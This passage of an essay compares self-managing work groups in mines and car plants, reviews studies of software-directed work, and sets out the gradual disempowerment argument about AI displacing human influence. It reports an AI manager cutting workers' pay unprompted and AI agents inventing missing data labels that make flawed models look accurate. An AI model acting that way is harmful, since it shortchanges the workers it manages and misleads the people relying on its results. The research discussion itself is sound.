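The comparison of the two composite teams partly answers the question about pay, since they had the same agreement and still performed differently. Cherns would add that pay is part of the organisation, so a good design includes a good pay system. This is a fair defence of the whole design, but it concedes most of Kelly's point about causes. A company that copied the team but left out the shared bonus couldn't count on the same results.

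A shared bonus also might not work without the team. A man who earned an extra pound for a team of 41 would receive about 2½ pence of it. His own group's piece rate would have given him a much stronger reason to work. The bonus may have worked in Durham because it rewarded finishing the cycle, and because men who rotated through one another's jobs could tell who was slacking. If so, the gain can't be credited to pay or self-management alone, because it needed both.

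The charge that the composite miners worked harder is more difficult to settle. They spent more than 99% of their time on the normal cycle, compared with 68% for the conventional miners. That is about 46% more time, and they produced 51% more coal per man. This rough comparison suggests that they produced more mostly by wasting less time, without working much faster, though part of the wasted time was waiting, and a shift with fewer pauses is more tiring. But the composite men had less than half as many absences for accidents and about half as many for sickness and related reasons, which would be surprising if the work was wearing them out. The evidence for Kelly is stronger in the last five months, when the load increased and the settled team's absences rose too.

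The study also shows jobs disappearing, though mainly among supervisors. When the composite faces ran smoothly, there was no need for one of the three overmen, the officials in charge of each shift.

Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, disagree with Kelly about how much autonomy British miners had. They describe miners with significant autonomy, a high level of control over their work and a lasting commitment to the group. This autonomy survived several attempts by management to weaken it with new pay systems and machines, which would be surprising if it had only been a concession that suited management. In their account, the miners finally lost it to full automation, which came with surveillance systems that let managers see how the work was done.

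## Later trials of self-managing work groups, and why many ended

The composite miners in Durham decided who did which job, but management decided how much coal they had to produce. Researchers call a team like theirs an autonomous work group, which is responsible for a whole task and divides the work among its members. Such a group may also choose its members or set its own pace or targets. The table shows who made each decision in four of the best-known trials, with a team on an ordinary assembly line in the last row for comparison.

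| Group | Dividing tasks | Pace | Members | Output targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite team, Durham | Group | Group, within a 24-hour cycle | Group | Management |
| Mining crew, Rushton, Pennsylvania | Group | Group | Job-bidding and seniority rules | Management |
| Production group, British sweet factory | Group | Mostly the group | Group had a say | Management |
| Assembly team, Volvo Uddevalla | Group | Mostly the group | Group | Management |
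| Line team, NUMMI car plant, California | Group, within strict methods | Assembly line | Management | Management |

The groups could decide how they worked, but not what the work was for or how much of it there should be. A group would be in the same position if an AI coordinator let it organise its own work but kept control of the targets.

Volvo's Kalmar plant was a partial exception. Christian Berggren, a Swedish researcher on industrial work, describes it in a chapter of Sandberg's *Enriching Production* (1995). Teams at Kalmar set their own targets for improving quality, and in two years some of them cut defects from one per car to one per fifty cars. But Volvo still decided how many cars it wanted and whether the plant should exist. The second of these is a fifth decision that none of these groups could make.

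### The weaving sheds in Ahmedabad

In 1953 A. K. Rice of the Tavistock Institute visited the Calico Mills, a textile company in Ahmedabad, India, that employed 9,000 people. According to Trist, Rice only mentioned, through an interpreter, that a group of workers might take charge of a group of looms. The workers in one automatic loom shed returned the next day with their own scheme and asked management to let them try it.

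Trist reports that the results exceeded expectations and that the company extended the method to its non-automatic sheds. When the Communist Party of India sent members into the city to campaign against the method, the workers stood by it, even though some of their families received threats.

The trial can't show how much the groups themselves contributed, because the workers negotiated a new payment scheme at the same time. But the method lasted in the automatic sheds, which were still using it and performing well more than twenty years later. The non-automatic sheds gradually went back to the old way of working. One possible reason is that the automatic looms had already disrupted the old jobs, whereas weavers in the other sheds had a 75-year-old routine to return to.

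### Rushton, where researchers had a comparison

The Rushton coal mine in Pennsylvania provided a stricter test. In 1973 the presidents of the mining company and the United Mine Workers union agreed to try autonomous crews in one of the mine's three sections. Goodman (1980) describes the changes in *Quality of Work Projects in the 1980's*. The company added two support workers to the usual crew of six and paid all eight the top rate. Everyone in the crew was expected to learn the others' jobs. The foreman stopped directing production and concentrated on safety.

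Tonnage alone would have been a poor measure of success, because a crew under a bad roof mines less coal however well it organises itself. Epple, Fidler and Goodman (1977), in *Estimating Economic Consequences in Organizational Effectiveness Experiments*, therefore estimated a production function, an equation that predicts a section's weekly output from conditions such as the state of the roof and the roadway, the size of the crew and the time it spent working. Their data covered 46 weeks before the change and 46 weeks after it.

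They then put the experimental section's conditions in 1974 into an equation based on ordinary crews:

effect of the experiment = actual average output − output predicted for an ordinary crew in the same conditions

The difference was too small to rule out chance. A prediction based on the experimental section's own 1973 record gave the same result. The equation also allowed for time the crew spent on its new duties, so time spent in meetings can't have hidden a gain in the hours when people were mining.

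This covered only the first year, and Epple and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions before they had more data. Goodman reports that over three years productivity rose slightly, practices became safer, attitudes improved and miners became more skilled. Trist, who worked on the project, describes the results as comparable to the earlier British ones. Goodman's more modest account seems more reliable, because he was an independent evaluator and his team corrected for mining conditions.

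### Satisfaction without more output

Wall, Kemp, Jackson and Clegg (1986) measured separately how people felt about their work and how much they produced. They followed workers at a British sweet manufacturer for two and a half years and compared autonomous groups with conventionally managed ones. The autonomous groups allocated jobs, organised their breaks, dealt with local production problems and trained new recruits.

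People in the autonomous groups found the work itself more satisfying, and this lasted. But the researchers found no clear effect on motivation, mental health or how well people performed. The company still saved money, because it needed fewer supervisors.

That saving can make a trial look more successful than it was. Suppose 100 operators have eight supervisors, and the company removes six of the supervisors without any change in output. Output per employee rises by about 6%, even though no operator produces more. The saving is real, but it comes from removing a layer of management, which supervisors have reason to oppose.

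### The argument over Uddevalla

Volvo opened its Uddevalla plant, on Sweden's west coast, in 1989. It had first planned an assembly line on which about 700 people would each do a two-minute task. After years of work with unions and researchers, Volvo instead set up 48 teams of seven to ten people, and each team built whole cars. A largely automated store sent each team a kit of parts for a specific car. Teams chose their own leaders and new members and planned their own overtime.

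Volvo had a practical reason to do this. Swedish unemployment was mostly below 3%, and the company couldn't easily find people willing to work on an assembly line.

In *Designed for Learning*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, the American researchers Paul Adler and Robert Cole compared the plant with NUMMI, a joint venture of Toyota and General Motors. NUMMI also had teams, but each member repeated a task of about a minute in exactly the prescribed way. The teams timed their own work and wrote the instructions, which managers and engineers had to approve. The table combines figures from Adler and Cole, Berggren and Sandberg.

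| Measure | Uddevalla | NUMMI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one person's work cycle | 1.5 to 3.5 hours | About 1 minute |
| Working hours per car | 36 to 39 (October 1992) | 21 (1986) |
| Customer complaints per 100 cars, 1992 models | 124 | 83 |
| Absence | 22% (1990) | About 3% |

Adler and Cole argued that a company can't keep improving a process it hasn't standardised. A worker whose one-minute task takes 65 seconds can see where the delay is, but when a two-hour job takes five minutes too long, the cause could be almost anywhere. A worker at Uddevalla told them that "you can feel it when the task isn't going right", but they saw no reliable way for one team to share what it had felt with the others.

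Berggren answered in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint* that the two plants weren't comparable. Uddevalla was using only half its capacity on one shift, and Toyota's body parts fitted together far more precisely than Volvo's. Adler and Cole themselves noted a ranking of how easy different makers' cars were to build, which put Toyota first and Volvo fifteenth. The hours in the table also come from different counting methods. These points don't show how much of the gap would remain after a fair adjustment, but a gap of 15 hours or more is large.

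Berggren thought the rate of improvement was more informative. A car took 59 hours at the end of 1990 and 36 by late October 1992, a fall of about an hour a month. By then Uddevalla had caught up with Volvo's main plant in Gothenburg, which used an assembly line. He also argued that Adler and Cole had visited too early. The teams had worked for years under a traditional management in a separate office building, and a new plant manager did not remove a layer of the hierarchy and start spreading the best teams' methods until mid-1992.

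Uddevalla's managers were confident they would reach 25 hours per car by the middle of 1993. Cutting an hour a month, they would have reached that target around September, and savings usually get harder to find as a plant improves. Volvo announced the plant's closure in November 1992, before the forecast could be tested.

The strongest part of Berggren's case has nothing to do with assembly hours. Because no team had to keep in step with the next, Uddevalla could build cars in any order, and by November 1992 customers had ordered 70% of its cars individually, compared with 35% at Gothenburg. Cars built to a forecast took about ten weeks longer to reach a buyer. Berggren put the cost of holding a finished car at 100 kronor a day:

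70 days × 100 kronor = 7,000 kronor

35 hours of assembly × 200 kronor = 7,000 kronor

On these figures, building to order saved as much as it cost to assemble the car. A comparison of assembly hours leaves out this saving, though it would have been smaller in a better market, where cars built to forecast sold faster.

Uddevalla's results for its workers were less impressive than its design would suggest. In a 1992 survey, job satisfaction there was about the same as in Gothenburg. In 1991, 90% of NUMMI's workers had described themselves as satisfied or very satisfied. Uddevalla's managers blamed high expectations. Most of NUMMI's workers had lost jobs at the old General Motors plant, which may have made them easier to please. Adler and Cole still thought Uddevalla would be the better place to work. Its high absence rate partly reflects generous Swedish sick pay, and their figure includes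 long-term disability.

### Where groups do better

The wider evidence is similarly uneven. Goodman's summary of American projects in the 1970s reports higher satisfaction in most, with strong reductions in absence, lateness and staff turnover. Productivity rose in about half and stayed the same in the rest. Morgeson and colleagues classify seven later studies of team-based work as three positive, three mixed (including the sweet factory) and one negative. They suggest that some companies adopted teams because teams were fashionable.

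*Assessing the Effectiveness of Sociotechnical Interventions* (1989) pooled 17 studies to estimate the average effect and find out why it varied. Two of the factors it identified were whether the groups were fully or only partly autonomous, and whether the change came with more pay. The pay finding supports Kelly's argument that researchers had credited group work with effects that came from better pay.

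Together, these studies are good evidence that autonomous groups usually make work more satisfying, and fair evidence that they reduce absence. The effect on productivity depends much more on the type of work. Groups should have the biggest advantage where the work is uncertain, because they can deal with a problem without waiting for someone more senior.

Suppose a group loses 60 minutes of production a week to meetings and training, but can fix in 5 minutes a fault that would otherwise stop work for 20. It saves 15 minutes per fault, so it needs more than four faults a week to gain time overall. It would lose time on a production line with few faults, but could gain hours in a mine where a bad roof often stops work.

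The trials fit this reasoning fairly well. In Durham, the difference in absence between two composite teams widened when the seam got worse. Uddevalla built police cars from scratch in fewer hours than Gothenburg needed to strip and convert a finished standard car. Adler and Cole limited their argument to fairly standardised products, and thought researchers largely agreed on what was needed where designs change often.

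There is weak evidence of the same effect at Rushton. In the experimental year, a bad roadway no longer seemed to reduce the autonomous section's output, perhaps because the crew had learned to work around it. But output became more sensitive to the state of the roof, which is hard to explain in the same way. Epple and colleagues thought both changes might be due to chance.

### How the trials ended

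At least three-quarters of the American projects that Goodman followed up had stopped working within five years, including every one in a unionised workplace. He doesn't say how many other management programmes last five years, so self-managing groups may not be unusually fragile. But he gives specific reasons for the failures. A project often depended on one sponsor, who left. Companies trained the first members carefully but neglected their replacements. People also found greater responsibility less rewarding once they were used to it.

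Much the same happened in Ahmedabad's non-automatic sheds. Training lapsed, senior managers turned their attention to marketing, and new middle managers arrived who knew little about the original scheme, which was enough to end the groups even without opposition.

Elsewhere, changes in pay ended the groups. In Britain's East Midlands coalfield in the early 1950s, area manager W. V. Sheppard organised groups of 20 to 25 miners who did every job on the coal face within a single shift, for the same daily wage. Trist describes productivity there as unusually high. Then the regional union negotiated special pay for the men who operated new equipment, and bonuses for other classes of worker followed. Men in the same group no longer had the same interests, and the conventional system returned within a year or two.

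At Rushton, equal pay caused a dispute. The mine opened a second autonomous section, where everyone would again get the top rate. Several experienced miners withdrew their applications at the last moment to stay with a foreman they liked, and some inexperienced recruits got the places. This broke no seniority rule, but miners who had waited years for the top rate resented it, and the union split over it. In 1975 its members narrowly voted against extending the experiment to the whole mine.

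Most of those voting had never belonged to an autonomous crew and had watched a favoured minority earn more, so their vote was not a judgment on whether such crews worked.

### Money and power

The simplest explanation for why all these trials ended is economic. If group work raises output only about half the time, many companies have little to lose by dropping it. Volvo also had too much factory capacity. Its sales of large cars fell from 280,000 in 1989 to 200,000 in 1992, while its plants other than Uddevalla and Kalmar, two in all, could build 300,000. Uddevalla and Kalmar only assembled cars and relied on Gothenburg for painted bodies. Once Swedish unemployment rose, Volvo no longer needed attractive jobs to recruit people.

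Volvo said that closing the two plants would save 350 million kronor a year. Berggren disputes this, noting that about 100 million of it came from writing off the investment early, an accounting change that saves no cash. Uddevalla's representatives on the company's study team estimated that closing their plant would save only 50 million. But they wanted to keep it open, and Berggren relied partly on interviews with its managers, so the true figure may lie in between.

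Volvo's closure of Kalmar is harder to explain by costs. Berggren considers Kalmar the best of Volvo's three Swedish plants. It needed an estimated five fewer assembly hours per car than Gothenburg on the same model, and its 1993 cars had 54 complaints per 100, compared with 90 for Gothenburg's. A company with too much capacity may sensibly close a small, efficient plant and keep a large, complete one, but in that case teams can't protect themselves by performing well.

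The other explanation is that the groups threatened people with the power to end them. When Trist asked the leader of Ahmedabad's textile union why other mills hadn't copied the Calico scheme, he replied that their owners didn't want to share power. The Standard Motor Company in Coventry is a clearer example. In the early 1950s its 12,000 workers organised much of the production themselves in large gangs, with only 70 foremen. The company paid much higher wages than its competitors, had lower costs and gained market share, but managers later strongly opposed the system.

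Trist is an important source for these cases, but he had spent his career promoting such groups. He attributed the end of some British trials to unconscious envy of the innovators, which is almost impossible to test. His more ordinary explanation is easier to believe: in the East Midlands, the groups made one level of underground management unnecessary, which would have benefited the company but put the managers at that level out of work.

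Workers and their representatives also used their power in this way. Volvo's Gothenburg unions wanted to save their members' jobs, and the labour representatives on the company's board supported closing Uddevalla and Kalmar. At Rushton, the miners voted against expansion. In both cases the people in the groups were a minority, and everyone else could outvote them.

Allsop and Wray argue that group work and modern "teamwork" differ mainly in the balance of power, which determines who gets to define how people work together. British mining shows how technology can change that balance. In the older mines, much of the miners' power came from knowing things that managers didn't. When a machine broke down or supplies ran short, the group negotiated extra pay with a junior official who had limited means of checking its account.

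Two changes weakened that position. Under a national pay agreement for mechanised faces, the deputies, who had previously looked after health and safety, became responsible for production and for deciding where men worked. At Rushton the foreman's role had changed in the opposite direction. Then, from the 1970s, the coal board introduced a computer system called MINOS. One part reported what was happening at the coal face as the work went on, and another monitored the machines' performance and condition.

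A manager on the surface could now see a stoppage without asking the group about it. This was probably part of the reason the groups didn't survive automation, since they had survived earlier machines and pay systems that also promised more coal. Surveillance can't explain the whole change, because automation also had a strong economic case and removed some of the work that the groups had coordinated.

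## What direction by software does to pay, effort and skill

The MINOS computer system showed British mine managers what was happening at the coal face, but people still decided what to do. Many employers now use software that also assigns tasks, rates workers or sets their pay. Nearly all the evidence about its effects comes from systems that follow fixed rules or make statistical predictions, not from language models like those that run the Stockholm café and Andon Market.

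### An AI manager that paid less

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested AI-set pay in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make things from them. They recruited 382 players as workers and gave each one three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated the worker beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker earned 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly. Workers also answered questions about their motivation and how fair the rating was.

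The researchers randomly gave each worker one of four kinds of manager. Two were people: a fellow player who had done well in training, and a player advised by an AI. The other two were programs, neither of them a language model. One was the same AI working alone, which used rules to judge how quickly the worker got through the steps towards a pickaxe. The other was a decision tree, a program that sorts cases by a series of simple tests, which the researchers had trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos.

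| Who rated the workers | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29¢ |
| Person with AI advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26¢ |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18¢ |
| Decision-tree AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11¢ |
| Workers themselves, beforehand | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28¢, if it had counted |

The rule-based AI paid workers about 40% less than the human managers did, but Dong and colleagues detected no drop in the workers' motivation or in how fairly they felt treated. Both dropped under the decision-tree AI, which paid about 60% less.

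The rule-based AI gave the lowest rating less often than people did. It paid less only because it almost never gave the highest, so the size of the pay cut depends on the pay scale. If an intermediate rating had paid 30 cents instead of 20, the same ratings would have cut pay by about 17%.

### Why motivation held up

Dong and colleagues explain the result through fairness. Under a human manager, workers felt much less fairly treated when their rating was lower than the one they had given themselves. Under the rule-based AI, this gap affected their sense of fairness less than half as much. Workers who felt fairly treated in one round tended to be more motivated in the next, so those who still felt fairly treated after a low rating kept working willingly.

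The researchers think people see a program as impartial and don't take its low ratings as disrespect. When a person gave the rating after seeing the AI's advice, workers cared about the gap again. The researchers warn of "silent exploitation", because workers' anger helps stop employers from cutting pay.

A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that people may mind missing the top rate much less than getting nothing. Workers in both AI groups saw the same robot figure with the same label, so knowing that the manager was a machine can't have been enough to keep them content. But the rule-based AI left a worker with nothing in only 11% of ratings, compared with 47% for the decision tree. The dislike of getting nothing could also explain the weaker reaction to low ratings, since a worker whom the rule-based AI marked down usually still got 20 cents.

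The finding that motivation didn't fall under the rule-based AI is also uncertain. The estimated change was −0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.05. That range includes −0.14, the change under the decision tree, so the rule-based AI may have lowered motivation just as much without the experiment detecting it.

The stakes were low, too. Over three rounds, the rule-based AI cost the average worker about 33 cents. Workers also received a fixed fee of $7.80, so their total pay fell by only about 4%. They couldn't talk to one another, so they couldn't discover that others were earning more. The session lasted about 40 minutes, and most of the players were young men. Someone who lost 40% of a real wage would have bills to pay and colleagues to compare pay with. The experiment is good evidence that an AI manager can lower pay without anyone telling it to, but much weaker evidence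 that employees would tolerate it.

An AI manager built on a language model could differ in either direction. It could give reasons for a low rating, which might calm people or give them something to argue with. Collins and colleagues found that models differ in how much weight they give to a worker's enjoyment. The few employees at Andon Market also disagree with one another about having an AI boss.

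### How many workers it affects

The widest survey of employers comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its paper *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises answers from over 6,000 mid-level managers. In the United States, 90% said their firms had at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

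Workers report much less of it. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) presents a survey by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. The survey covered over 70,000 workers, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. The newest official figures are in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) by Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions. They cover only the EU employees among the more than 36,600 people interviewed face to face in 35 countries for Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*.

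| What the software does | Joint Research Centre, EU workers | Eurofound, EU employees |
|---|---|---|
| Sets working hours or shifts | 24% | 10% |
| Assigns tasks | 21% | 18% |
| Monitors performance | Measured in other ways | 19% |

The OECD's figure is higher mainly because the OECD counts any firm that uses software for at least one of 15 purposes, even if the software only collects data. A company with a rostering program in one department counts as much as one that manages every job with software. The two worker surveys also have different results on working hours, probably because their questions differed. Only 2% of EU workers were subject to all four main types of monitoring and algorithmic management that the Joint Research Centre identified. None of these totals separates language models from much simpler programs.

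Nearly two-thirds of the managers the OECD surveyed who used the tools reported at least one problem with them. The most common was unclear accountability for a wrong decision (28%), followed by being unable to follow the software's logic (27%) and poor protection of workers' health (27%). Still, 60% thought the tools had improved their own decisions. American managers commonly believed the software reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers more often saw no effect or an increase. These are managers' opinions of their own decisions, so they are weak evidence that the decisions got better or fairer.

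Eurofound also asked employees about their jobs. People under algorithmic management reported more intense work and more job strain, meaning demands that exceed the support and freedom a worker has. The link with strain was strongest for scheduling and monitoring and weakest for assigning tasks. Monitoring was also associated with slightly more exhaustion in jobs that were already strained. Assigning tasks is the function closest to role inversion, so its weaker link with strain is mildly reassuring, at least for the simpler software that most of these people probably use.

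But employers may install such software where work is already hectic, so these figures can't show that the software causes the strain. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), which uses the Joint Research Centre's survey, found reduced autonomy and more intense work almost only in Central and Eastern Europe. In Western Europe the effects were generally neutral, which the paper attributes to labour market institutions. The two regions also differ in other ways, including the kinds of work people do, but the contrast suggests that similar software needn't lead to worse jobs.

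### Drivers and other platform workers

Online platforms, which match freelancers with clients, go further than most employers. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) reports on almost 4,000 online platform workers in 15 EU countries. About 78% said the platform tracked their time, and 53% said it monitored their screens. Eurofound classed 43% as under "comprehensive control", a combination of close monitoring, rankings, little choice of tasks and penalties for poor ratings. The share was over half among software developers, so close control by software evidently isn't limited to simple, repetitive jobs. Eurofound suggests that platforms control professional work by splitting it into specific tasks.

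Uber's records allow a rare comparison of pay before and after a change in the software. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues used data protection law to get the records of 258 UK drivers from the company, covering 1.5 million trips. Uber used to base fares on time and distance and keep a fixed share, most recently 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, in which software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

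| Average, adjusted for inflation | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Share of time not spent waiting, implied by these figures | 60% | 53% |

Roughly four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay came from longer waits. Uber doesn't pay for waiting, so it has little reason to keep waits short. Drivers blamed a recruitment drive, and higher fares may also have put passengers off. Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing, and the drivers who volunteered their records may have been unhappier than most. Uber rejected the findings, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025).

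The change in how Uber divides each fare is easier to attribute to the software. Uber's average share stayed at 25%, as the company had said, but it now took over half of some fares and lost money on others. It tended to take a bigger share of expensive trips. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Drivers could check a fixed 25% share, but they now see only a weekly average.

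Apps had taken some of the Indian platform workers in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026) from unemployment to steady earnings, though many had few alternatives. The workers suspected the apps of favouring new joiners or people who worked longer hours. When they were penalised or lost their account, they wanted to raise it with a person instead of a chatbot.

Software can also be fairer than a supervisor with favourites. Dong and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people worked more productively under AI management because they valued its consistency, especially when they expected a human manager to be biased. The benefit depends partly on who the software replaces. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) mentions research in which monitoring made women in gig work feel safer. It also mentions a "lenient" form of algorithmic management. Binns and colleagues mention couriers for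 the delivery app Wolt who found its software less harsh than Uber's.

### Warehouses

Many warehouse workers carry a handheld device that records how fast they work, and managers judge them mainly by whether they meet a set pace. Robots can make the work physically easier while the company raises that pace. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) describes Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran's comparison of Amazon warehouses with and without robots. The comparison covered more than 140 warehouses, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

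The warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones, which keep people off work, but 77% more less serious injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, which don't. Total injuries therefore rise unless severe injuries were nearly twice as common as minor ones to begin with. An employer that counts only lost working days would miss the increase in minor injuries.

The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Some who worked with robots called the job "not physically exhausting", but they also described very repetitive work and, in some cases, targets two to three times as high as elsewhere. The robots had taken over heavy lifting and long walks, which probably explains the fall in severe injuries. Faster, more repetitive work probably explains much of the rise in minor injuries, which was sharpest at busy times such as Prime Day. If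 so, Amazon could reduce minor injuries by lowering the targets, while keeping the fall in severe ones. But the study compared robotic warehouses with traditional ones, so it can't separate the effects of the software's targets from those of the robots.

### Whether people can still judge the plan

Workers can object to a bad plan only if they know enough to recognise one. They might lose that knowledge through lack of practice (deskilling) or never acquire it (never-skilling).

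The evidence for never-skilling is stronger. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews controlled experiments and describes a repeated pattern in which people do better with AI help but no better, or worse, once it is gone. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites randomised trials by Liu, Christian and colleagues with 1,222 participants, in which AI help made people less persistent and worse at working alone. It also cites a trial in which students learned more from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class. The AI's design therefore matters a great deal, and designing a coordinator to get tasks finished gives it no incentive to teach.

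Nobody seems to have run such a trial on people who have spent months carrying out an AI's plan. Participants in the Human Tool experiment planned better trips when an agent led, but that isn't evidence that they could later plan a good one alone.

The best-known field evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2025 study of experienced doctors at several centres. Before the centres introduced AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it. The result is a reason to run better trials but not much more, because the study included only 19 doctors and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per procedure also didn't fall significantly,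 which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill.

A small experiment with office workers is more relevant to judging an AI's plan. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals an AI agent and 30 minutes to do a data-science task that a large company had used in hiring. They had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using data that didn't record who had left.

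An agent working on its own typically makes up the missing labels. For example, it might label everyone who works late as a leaver, then use late working to predict who leaves. The model appears over 90% accurate, but only because the labels were based on late working in the first place. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 had this fault in their work, even though the instructions had pointed out the gap in the data.

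Participants who delegated more finished more of the task, but their solutions were more often invalid and they understood those solutions less well. Experts more often split up the problem themselves and questioned the agent's output, but finished less of the task. Participants who trusted the agent felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better.

Ma and colleagues studied 20 people who chose for themselves how much to delegate, so they can't show that delegating caused the misunderstanding, and they present their findings as hypotheses. Still, these participants had the whole brief, all the data and the power to change the plan. A worker with one fragment of the job would find the same fault much harder to spot.

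People who check an AI's work may never learn whether it is better than they are, according to a theoretical analysis by de Véricourt and Gürkan cited in *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026). The owner of the flat, who approves her coordinator's repairs, may likewise never learn when to trust it.

Software can also make workers' knowledge useless even when they haven't forgotten it. Uber drivers learn over years which trips, times and places pay well. To estimate what that knowledge was worth, Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay for the next year's trips from over 60 facts about each one. The predictions score 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average.

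| Trained on | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54.02 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |

After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, what had worked for drivers in 2022 was worse than useless in 2023. By 2024 pay was predictable again for anyone who had learned the new pattern, so drivers may be able to rebuild their knowledge, but they would have to do so again whenever Uber made another change as large.

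## The gradual disempowerment argument, premise by premise

Uber's new pricing made much of its drivers' knowledge useless, but the company still needed them to drive. The gradual disempowerment argument is about what happens to people's influence when institutions stop needing them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply it to the economy, the state and culture. It has five main premises:

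1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour and thought.
2. AI will replace most of that labour and thought.
3. As institutions need people less, people will have less influence over them.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture will reinforce one another.
5. The result may be irreversible.

None of this requires AI systems to seek power or suddenly become much more capable. Each company or ministry only has to hand over whatever AI does better or more cheaply. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might live comfortably but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

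### Premise 1: institutions serve people partly because they need them

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a product. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' dependence on people is a less visible but more important source of influence. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers, so both have reasons to keep people fairly healthy, educated and willing. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century.

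The evidence is mostly historical. States that needed skilled workers and motivated armies built schools and extended political rights. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens.

The comparison with oil states also shows a limit of the argument. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions can outlast one of the needs that helped build them, though Norway isn't a full test because it still needs its citizens' work. Retired people also do well in many countries without working, partly because they vote.

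The economist Tyler Cowen raised a more basic doubt in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), asking when humans were ever in control. He points out that an individual has almost no bargaining power if the rest of society unites against them, but societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals. He thinks people are safe because the powerful don't collude, and he sees no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to collude either.

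Kulveit and colleagues can accept much of this. They claim that institutions serve people fairly well, not that people control them. Their scenario also doesn't need collusion, since an employer may replace its staff because a competitor has done so. Many separate employers and shops have their own reasons to deal with Cowen's individual. If those reasons disappeared, each could ignore that person without coordinating with the others.

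### Premise 2: AI will replace most human labour and thought

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for the new tasks as well. Companies can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while a person needs years of training. Employing people also involves taxes and safety rules that mostly don't apply to AI. And people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make it easier for AI to take those jobs.

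AI could be better than any individual and still lose to a team, however. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model firms that need both coding and writing. They rate a team's competence by the harmonic mean of its average skills, which penalises a weak spot heavily:

competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8 when working alone, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. Together they average 5 at each, for a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 at both would have a competence of 4, so it would beat either person alone but lose to the pair if cost and everything else were equal.

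The model also includes people who are poor at both tasks but make large teams more productive by helping others work together. AI agents aren't yet good at helping others work together. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 tests in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because they misunderstood one another, lost information or didn't check the work properly.

This objection is mostly about timing. In the same model, if AI agents learn to coordinate much better than people, large firms staffed mainly by AI can undercut mixed ones, and human employment can fall suddenly. Imas and colleagues present this as a scenario rather than a forecast.

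The economics writer Noah Smith gives a different reason for thinking people will keep their jobs, which Mohseni (2026) discusses in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Smith argues that the supply of AI is limited, so even if AI is better at everything, companies may use it only where it is most valuable and pay people well to do the rest. But he allows that if companies can turn energy into more computing, they might earn more by using the energy for AI than by leaving it for people to live on.

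According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people will probably have to compete against teams of people and AI before any of this happens. Role inversion belongs to this in-between period, which could be short or last for decades.

### Premise 3: people will lose influence as institutions need them less

The most detailed criticism is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that if AI systems don't earn wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. These owners could have AI invest their money, and governments could tax any income that AI systems did earn. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, adds that people will still be able to vote and to regulate AI.

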